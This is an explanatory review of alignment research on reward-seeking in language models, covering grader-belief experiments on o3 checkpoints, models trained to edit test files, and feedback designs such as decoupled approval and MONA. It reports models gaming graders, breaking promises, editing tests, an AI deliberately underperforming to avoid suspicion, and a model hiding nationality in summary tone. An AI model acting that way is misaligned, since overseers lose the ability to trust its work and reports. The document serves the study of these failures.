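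Consider a model that cares only about users, so that g is zero. If it learns only what the grader prefers and assumes that users agree, then s_U changes along with s_G. The log-odds differ by 2u between the two copies, and the model looks like a reward-seeker. With opposite preferences, the difference between the copies is

(b + g − u) − (b − g + u) = 2(g − u)

The ordinary taste b now cancels out, and the same model gives −2u, which correctly shows that it sides with users. But the result measures only relative influence, so a gap of zero could come from a model that ignores both authorities or from one that follows both equally.

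The measure that Højmark and colleagues use has the same form:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

R is the share of answers that contain feature f, such as a comprehension, and "logit" means the log-odds of that share. A positive Δ means the model's answers follow the grader's preference.

They use log-odds because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. A rise from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89 to 99 per cent adds 2.5. The log-odds would be infinite if every answer had the feature, so they in effect add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without. If all 300 answers have the feature, this gives log-odds of 5.7.

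### Testing the method on models with known targets

To check the measurement, the researchers needed models whose targets they already knew. They made three from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. The first was meant to please users, the second to please the grader, and the third to please OpenAI's leadership.

They first gave the original model workspaces full of conflicting preferences and instructed it to act for one authority. They kept the attempts in which it did so, and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing this authority appeared to be its own goal. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the model on the results.

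On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority for all three models. When users held the opposite preference, the two copies of the model trained to please the grader differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions. The method also worked on three more complicated coding tests for the model trained to please the grader and the model trained to please the leadership.

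The method partly failed for the model trained to please users. On those three tests, averaged across the three style choices, this model slightly favoured the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and fine-tuning had produced a weaker preference for users than the preferences it produced in the other two models. Compared with the original, the model had still shifted towards users.

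That explanation is plausible. In the simplified formula, if g is 1 and training raises u from 0.2 to 0.9, the model has become much more responsive to users but still sides with the grader. The explanation also means that a small positive gap in an unfamiliar model does not prove that the model prioritises its grader, especially since one authority's documents may happen to be more convincing than another's. A change in the gap between two checkpoints is better evidence, because both learned from the same documents.

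### How the gap changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then measured four checkpoints from the stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of the six possible pairs of four authorities, three style choices and two directions. They tested each copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small and changed much less. The late checkpoint had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular.

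The increase was large on the short Python problems and on a test called Broken Promises. It was smaller and less certain on problems that combined coding with a moral dilemma, and on a set of realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why. The models may seek reward less in those settings, or may fail to recall the documents there.

The rise could also occur because later checkpoints absorb or recall the documents better. The small gaps between other authorities can't by themselves rule this out, because if better recall doubled every authority's influence, a moderate gap would double but a gap near zero would stay near zero. However, Højmark and colleagues examined recall, longer reasoning and several other explanations directly, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change.

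### Honesty that depends on the grader

A large gap on a choice between kinds of quotation marks shows whose preference the model follows when the choice doesn't otherwise matter, but not what the model would sacrifice to satisfy its grader. The researchers therefore wrote new documents about a more serious conflict. For one copy of the model, the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences.

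In Broken Promises, a supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a file-editing tool. The model makes the promise, then finds that it can't finish the programming task without the tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke the promise. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the published rates and don't appear in the paper.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
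|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, for example, the gap is ln(0.87 / 0.13) − ln(0.09 / 0.91), or 1.90 + 2.31 = 4.21. The odds that the model would break its promise were about 68 times as high under one belief as under the other, compared with about twice as high for the early checkpoint.

Before it read the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. It then kept its promise in 91 per cent of runs, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs.

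Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they discussed honesty and promises so much, which is a reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the unit tests would fail if it stopped there, decided to finish the task, and described its plan as deception. The researchers chose this transcript by hand, but the rates do not depend on it. They also found a much larger gap on Log Falsification for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

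### Models trained to hack

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Both had learned to pass programming tasks by editing the test files. Because another group had trained them, these models provided an independent check on the method.

On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour, measured by comparing comprehensions with loops, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents describing OpenAI's grader and leadership may also have been less relevant to Kimi. On most of the other tests, both hackers favoured the grader more than the original models did, though Kimi did not on Broken Promises.

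The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them would not explain why a model changed its quotation marks or loops. Training on one way to cheat seems to have made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to its grader in general. Yudelson and Ivanov, who also trained versions of these two base models to hack, found little sign of a general drive for reward. The two results may be compatible, since a model may follow a grader's style preferences when this has no downside but still not search its environment for a reward function to exploit.

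### Approval as an end or as a means

These experiments show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change what it does. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it as a means to something else, so the experiments do not show which of these motivates the model.

One reader of the toy experiment thought that the late checkpoint was probably close to an agent that wants reward in the current episode, because it followed obvious hints against its instructions. The reader reasoned that a model with a secret long-term goal would avoid doing this, since it would reveal that something was wrong with the model. One of the researchers disagreed. He said that a model with a long-term goal might correctly expect that nobody would retrain it heavily for failing a toy test, and that this model had not yet been through any safety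 training that would have taught it to hide such behaviour. He didn't think the model was capable enough to be pursuing a hidden long-term goal, but he concluded that current methods could not determine what it wanted.

The study's evidence of a rise during ordinary training is also limited, because it comes from a single run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. The study also omits authorities that might influence a model more than the four it includes, such as OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

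Fine-tuning on millions of words about graders may change more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the original and fine-tuned models broadly on unrelated prompts. They needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, so if another model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether it didn't seek reward or hadn't absorbed the beliefs. A more capable model might also detect that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences.

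### Evidence from inside the network

Another approach is to look for signs of the grader in a model's internal activity. Anthropic has reported evidence of this kind in its system cards, which describe its testing of each new model. Højmark and colleagues summarise the findings from two of these cards.

Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes wrote down guesses about what a grader would check and adapted its answers to them. Anthropic also monitored the model's activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of a network. Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

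Anthropic studied Claude Fable 5 with linear probes, simple formulas that each read one piece of information from the model's activations. The probes showed that the model represented environments that were easy to hack differently from others. This difference grew during training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic altered the activations to weaken the model's representation of its grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

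The change in Fable 5's behaviour is the stronger evidence, because it shows that the model used this information to earn reward. But a conscientious model might also use it, for example to work out what an unclear task required. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat these results as findings about awareness of graders, not as measurements of reward-seeking. An experimenter could test for a link between the two by weakening the same representation in a task where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, and checking whether the model then does more of what the user wants.

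### Do these results refute Turner's forecast?

Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he sets three conditions for proving him wrong. The system must choose the reward signal over the task more than 70 per cent of the time, have learned this from standard training, and try to influence the signal itself. Deceiving whatever assigns the reward would count as influencing the signal, but finding an unintended way to complete the task would not. The evidence can come from a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication.

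None of the results so far meets all three conditions.

| Result | Chooses the signal over the task | Came from standard training | Tries to influence the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late o3 checkpoint breaks promises | No, because breaking the promise completes the task | Yes, apart from the instilled beliefs | No |
| Late o3 checkpoint follows hints about reward | Sometimes, but only in a toy task | Yes | No |
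| gpt-oss-120b edits its tests | Not measured across varied tasks | Arguably, though Redwood set out to produce a hacker | Yes |

The 87 per cent figure is above Turner's threshold, but it measures a different choice. In Broken Promises, the model sacrifices honesty, while completing the task also earns reward. In the toy task, following the hint means disobeying the instruction, but the model only gives the answer it expects to score well and does not tamper with the scoring.

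Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview that comes closer to influencing the signal. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was trying to deceive whoever judged the work, but one incident can't show a reliable preference across tasks.

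To find out whether a model prefers the signal to the task, researchers would have to give it many different tasks in which it could do the work or alter its score, but not both. Højmark and colleagues have not run that experiment. A model could therefore follow its grader's preferences closely enough to be a strong reward-seeker by their definition and still not be a reward optimiser by Turner's.

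Turner also made a second forecast, about where such a motive would come from. It would fail only if the first forecast failed and evidence also showed that the model had not simply picked up the idea from text about badly behaved AIs. For example, researchers could reproduce the result in a model that had never read about AI, or show that it persisted after they had reliably removed the stereotype. The o3 and gpt-oss-120b experiments don't provide such evidence, because both models had learned about graders and rewards in pretraining.

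## What this means for the outer alignment problem

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" in 2019 for systems in which one optimiser produces another. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser, and its criterion for choosing between possible networks, such as expected return, the base objective. Sometimes the network the algorithm finds is also an optimiser: it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective.

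The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. A network that runs on habits has no mesa-objective. Programmers might therefore avoid the inner problem by preventing mesa-optimisers from forming, but they would still face the outer problem.

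These definitions leave open how close the match has to be, and in which situations. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) collects several later answers. Under one of Hubinger's definitions, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal under it is aligned, assuming perfect optimisation and unlimited data. Paul Christiano mostly uses the term for the first step of a two-step plan, where the first step is to find an objective that captures what people want well enough and the second is to build a system that has internalised it. Daniel Ziegler defines it roughly as a guarantee that developers can grade every training situation the AI can understand.

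### Three demands under one name

People who call for outer alignment may be asking for any of three things:

- The objective is safe to maximise. A system that pursued it without limit would still do what people want.
- The feedback is correct in training. The grader gives the right score to everything the system actually tries.
- The feedback instils the wanted goal. A system trained on it ends up pursuing the outcome.

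An objective that is safe for the date-parsing agent to maximise would have to rank working code above every way of editing the tests or the log, including ways nobody has thought of. For the feedback to be correct, the ten tests only need to score the functions the agent writes during training properly. Whether those tests lead the agent to aim for working code also depends on its pretraining, the order of its tasks and the wording of its instructions.

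An objective can meet some of these demands and fail others. The CoinRun agent received correct feedback on every training level, but it learned to run to the right. An agent that maximised the reward for coins would have played as intended.

Turner argues that no physical grader could be strictly safe to maximise, because modifying the grading program could produce a higher number than the program gives when all goes well. Penalties don't prevent tampering if the agent plans far enough ahead. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 points per step. An agent that tampers loses 10 points in each of the 20 steps it needs to take control of the program, then earns 1 point per step. Over N steps, tampering earns N − 220 points and honest work earns 0.8N, so tampering gives the higher total if N is above 1,100.

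This argument applies to an agent that wants the program's future output. An agent that wants working code gains nothing from a higher number, and neither does a planner that judges possible futures by its current reward function. So unless some system is going to maximise the objective, developers don't need one that is safe to maximise.

### Correct feedback and wanted goals

An agent can learn the right or the wrong goal from either correct or flawed feedback. The table shows the four possibilities for the date-parsing agent, whose user wants the day first.

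| | The agent comes to want working code | The agent comes to want passed tests |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tests are right | Scores ten, and still puts the day first if it later meets a wrong test | Scores ten, but puts the month first if it later meets a wrong test |
| The tenth test is wrong | Scores nine and gives the user a correct function | Scores ten and gives the user a wrong function |

When all the tests are correct, they reward wanting working code and wanting to pass the tests equally, so which motive the agent develops depends on something else. The agent may come to want working code because its pretraining already inclined it that way. Developers can also add tasks on which the two motives lead to different functions. For instance, they could show the agent tests that contradict the user's request, then score its function with hidden tests that match the request. If the desire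 to pass tests is stronger early on and no task separates the motives, even perfectly correct feedback can increase the difference.

When the tenth test is wrong, an agent that wants to pass the tests earns one more point than an agent that wants to do what the user intended. An agent learns to want passed tests only if it sometimes acts on that motive and training lasts long enough. In the one-parameter model used earlier, suppose the agent starts by following the tests over the user in 1 per cent of attempts, and one task in fifty has a wrong test. After 1,000 updates that share is still only about 1.1 per cent, and it takes about 13,500 updates to reach half. An agent can therefore finish flawed training with the intended motive if training stops early enough. Inoculation prompting may also help by changing what the reward strengthens.

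Some grading errors don't favour either motive. A test that fails one function in ten at random lowers both agents' scores equally, which makes training noisier without pushing the model towards the wrong goal. The number of errors a grader makes is therefore a poor guide to the harm they do, which depends on whether they reward one motive more than the other.

### Turner's case against the split

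In his essay, Turner criticises the strategy of capturing what people want in an objective, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He thinks each step is unnecessary, and that some may be harder than the whole alignment problem.

The strategy needs robust grading, evaluation that stays accurate even when a very capable system searches for its errors. Turner argues that developers need this only if they have built a grader optimiser, and that they would do better to build an AI that cares about the outcome itself.

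Turner also denies that a loss has to express what people want. (A loss is a score that training tries to reduce, like a reward with the sign reversed.) He compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Reward shaping, for example, already rewards steps that nobody values in themselves. On this view, developers should ask what each score will strengthen in the network. Turner thinks this matters most early and midway through training, because an extremely capable AI could block any update that conflicted with its goals.

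Even correct feedback can damage a good goal. Turner imagines developers searching for situations in which an AI that already cares about people would leave the lab without permission. They find one in which it falsely believes that someone outside is dying and that there is no time to ask. If they penalise it for leaving, they may teach it to care less about people in danger.

Turner's remaining objection is to making an AI care about only one thing. He expects trained systems to acquire many values, as people do, and thinks this makes total failure easier to avoid. An AI that strongly valued both people and paperclips would protect people as well as make paperclips. He accepts that having many values also makes complete success harder, and that an AI might value people too weakly for them to benefit.

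Turner takes people as evidence that inner alignment is unnatural. The brain's reward circuitry trains us, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximise its output, so his loyalty is a failure of inner alignment. Maximising that output would also be bad for people. Turner cites a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. The stimulation was so pleasurable that she spent whole days pressing the button and neglected her family and her hygiene. He concludes that values like ours have only ever arisen through failures of inner alignment, so insisting on inner alignment rules out the only known way to produce those values.

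This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Whatever process formed human values would be the only one known to have done so, and the actual one also produces cruel people. Turner himself guesses that the evidence is worth about one bit, enough to double the odds in favour of his view.

Hubinger has conceded part of the criticism. He says, in a passage that Turner quotes, that the biggest mistake in the terminology was the assumption that developers should start by finding a loss function that matches what they want, and then aim for a model that pursues it. Turner agrees that developers should reward good behaviour, other things being equal, and that for chess they can simply reward winning, because a program can check who has won.

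### What still depends on the grader

Developers who don't want an AI to maximise its reward still have to worry about errors in the reward, because those errors reduce the fitness of the intended motivation. Turner wrote an imaginary exchange with Hubinger that makes a similar point, and Hubinger accepted it as a reasonable account of his view. In it, a person watches an AI solve mazes and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin. Turner points out that a fake video could fool this person, but says this is harmless if the AI has learned to want gold coins. Hubinger agrees in principle, but expects that in practice developers will need more feedback to rule out an AI that wants silver coins, and possibly to discourage deception during training.

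Turner's alternative also depends on knowing which feedback produces which goals, and nobody has a reliable theory of this. He calls this the bottleneck and doubts that a precise theory will arrive in time. One reader of his essay agreed that a loss shapes a network without determining its goal, but thought this made alignment harder because it leaves developers with less control. Brown and Young could predict the preferences of agents in small mazes, but experiments on inoculation prompting in language models have given conflicting results. Turner answers that inner alignment would require the same knowledge, since it also means giving a network a particular motive. That is a fair reply to people who prefer inner alignment, but the theory is still missing. Until someone has one, developers have good reason to keep feedback correct, so that it at least doesn't reward the wrong motive over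 the right one.

Some systems also keep using a grader after training. Best-of-n sampling and planning with a learned reward function select for high scores by design, so their graders have to be robust to that search regardless of the network's goals. Training is also a search, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that it can exploit a grader's errors too. How robust a grader has to be therefore depends on how much search it will face during and after training.

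### When an objective rewards the means

An objective can look almost right and still be disastrous to maximise. Marklund and colleagues study objectives that confuse terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which people want only because they lead to something else. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If her reason is health, an assistant that assumes she prefers the taste will cook more vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

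In their formal version, r(s) is the true reward in state s. V(s) is the state's value, which reflects the rewards that will follow from it under the best policy. A state can have a low reward and a high value because it leads somewhere good. A proxy reward conflates the two to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it earns 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches the instrumental goal, where it earns −1. It can stay there, or move on to the terminal goal, where it earns M and then returns to the common state.

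Take ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps per round on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, which earns −1 per step. Suppose a proxy mistakenly gives 5 at the instrumental goal and is right everywhere else. The proxy then gives 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, for moving on and 5 per step for staying. An agent that maximises the proxy will stay at the instrumental goal and get the lowest possible true reward.

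With these numbers, a degree of conflation just above 2 per cent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, maximising the proxy gives an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The example is so sensitive because the agent cannot return often to the state with the highest reward and can easily remain in a state that has a high value but a poor reward.

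Common methods of learning rewards from human choices can cause this error even when the choices are sensible. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour may consider what will happen after each clip ends, but the usual algorithm assumes that they compare only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues analyse comparisons between single steps from the same starting state, and prove that the learned reward equals V apart from a constant if the comparisons link all the states and the data are unlimited. For ε = 0.01, an agent that maximises this reward will stay at the instrumental goal whenever M is above about 1.01.

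Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. Earlier researchers had trained it on a learned reward that was high near the top of the ladder, and getting the key would have ended the game, so the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and nothing more once the patient has recovered, it may keep asking for short periods of resistance and never build up to a cure. They caution that their theorem on slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their formula exactly.

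The result matters most directly for whether an objective is safe to maximise. It also matters for whether feedback is correct in training, because the algorithm can misinterpret sensible choices and then reward the wrong states. It doesn't predict which goal a network will acquire, because the theorem assumes a policy that maximises the proxy. For example, the agent on the ladder may have had reward as its goal, or it may only have learned a habit of standing there.

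The trouble comes from adding up values over time. An agent that looks only one step ahead should choose the next state with the highest value. With the numbers above, and counting the common state as 0, the terminal goal has a value of about 99.0 and the instrumental goal about 97.1. An agent at the instrumental goal that compares only these two values will move to the terminal goal.

### Feedback designs and what they assume

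Two of the designs below, decoupled approval and MONA, use this idea. A supervisor judges an action by where it is likely to lead, and training does not credit the action with later rewards. Supervising individual steps also gives feedback along the way, but later rewards usually still affect how earlier steps are trained. The designs are based on different expectations about what ordinary training will make a system pursue.

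| Design | What ordinary training might make the system pursue | What the design requires |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled approval | A high recorded score, by tampering with the feedback | An accurate supervisor, and tampering that affects every rating equally |
| MONA | A high total reward, through plans that people do not understand | A supervisor who can judge each step without seeing its results |
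| Supervising steps | A right final answer, by any route | Someone who can tell whether each step is valid |

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), researchers at DeepMind, proposed decoupled approval in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the policy independently picks one action to carry out and another to ask the supervisor about. The algorithm then learns only from the rating of the action it asked about:

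Δθ = α × d × ∇log π_θ(k)

Here k is the action in the question and d is the rating that arrives, which tampering may have changed.

Suppose a coding agent can either write a function, which the supervisor rates 1, or edit the log, which the supervisor rates 0. Editing the log adds 100 to the next rating, and the agent does it 10 per cent of the time.

| Action the algorithm learns from | Average rating for writing the function | Average rating for editing the log |
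|---|---|---|
| The one the agent carried out | 1 | 100 |
| The one the agent asked about | 11 | 10 |

With decoupling, the tampering raises both averages by 10, so writing the function still has the higher average. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering doesn't change the average policy-gradient update if it adds the same amount to every rating.

They tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. These are the results for ordinary reinforcement learning and for the policy-gradient versions of approval:

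| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed. Most of the improvement came from looking only one step ahead, and decoupling removed the rest of the excess tampering. Uesato and colleagues warn that looking one step ahead may help less in other tasks, especially where a single action can have a large effect.

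The agent trained with decoupled approval achieved about 7 per cent less return than the agent with secure rewards. The drawbacks could be much greater with human supervisors. The experiment simulated approval with a network that had already learned from the true rewards, and most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. People would also have to judge actions that the agent never carried out. The proof fails if an action can specifically raise its own rating, for example by persuading the supervisor that such actions are good.

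In another version of the method, based on a different learning algorithm, leaving out a statistical correction raised tampering from 12 to 19 per cent, although the feedback was the same. Uesato and colleagues conclude that one can't tell what an algorithm will optimise from the feedback function alone. This is a problem for any definition of outer alignment based only on the objective.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a similar idea to language models. It comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, and targets hacks in which an early step sets up a reward for a later one. Ordinary training strengthens the action at step i according to

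r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

MONA replaces the later rewards with the supervisor's estimate, made at step i, of how useful the action will be:

r_i + approval_i

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, then for the number of tests its code passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its code scored well on them and badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model's measured score was lower, but its code did better on the good tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in that MONA did not let the reward for passing the tests reinforce how the model wrote them.

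In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model did not mention nationality in its summaries but conveyed it through their tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities did not affect its score.

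The supervisor must not base approval on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as the approval. The model in training learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries, even though it was still trained to optimise only one step at a time.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still hardcode the answers to its own tests. MONA also gives up good strategies that the supervisor would not recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that top players at first thought was a blunder. A program trained on people's approval would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.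 They add that MONA removes only the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacks, so a model that had acquired a long-term goal in some other way might still carry one out.

The models that hacked under ordinary training had also received a reward at each step, so feedback on steps was not enough by itself to prevent hacking. Developers often use such feedback to improve reasoning rather than to prevent hacking. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) distinguishes outcome supervision, where the algorithm sees a model's full working but learns only whether the result was right, from process supervision, where it also receives a label for each step, 1 if the step is valid and 0 if not. Developers can save effort by labelling only every third or tenth step.

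If two mistakes in a calculation cancel out, outcome supervision rewards both. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) notes that labels on steps can expose errors that the final answer hides. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that step-level supervision substantially outperforms outcome-level supervision because it identifies more precisely what went right or wrong. But labelling steps is expensive and may require experts or formal verification, and the labels are hard to define where nobody can say whether an intermediate step is correct. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step-level feedback can make training less stable and encourage needlessly long reasoning. If every valid step earns a point, a model can gain points by adding steps.

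Researchers have looked for cheaper ways to label the steps of a solution. Math-Shepherd labels them automatically. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to check solutions by reasoning about them, labelling each step and predicting whether the answer is right. Training rewards only the prediction, but the model also gets better at checking steps because the prediction depends on those checks.

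These savings may bring back the problem that MONA is meant to solve. Farquhar and colleagues rule out labels like Math-Shepherd's for MONA because they depend on how attempts turn out. In the programming experiment, the trivial tests would have received good labels under this method, since the code that followed them passed.
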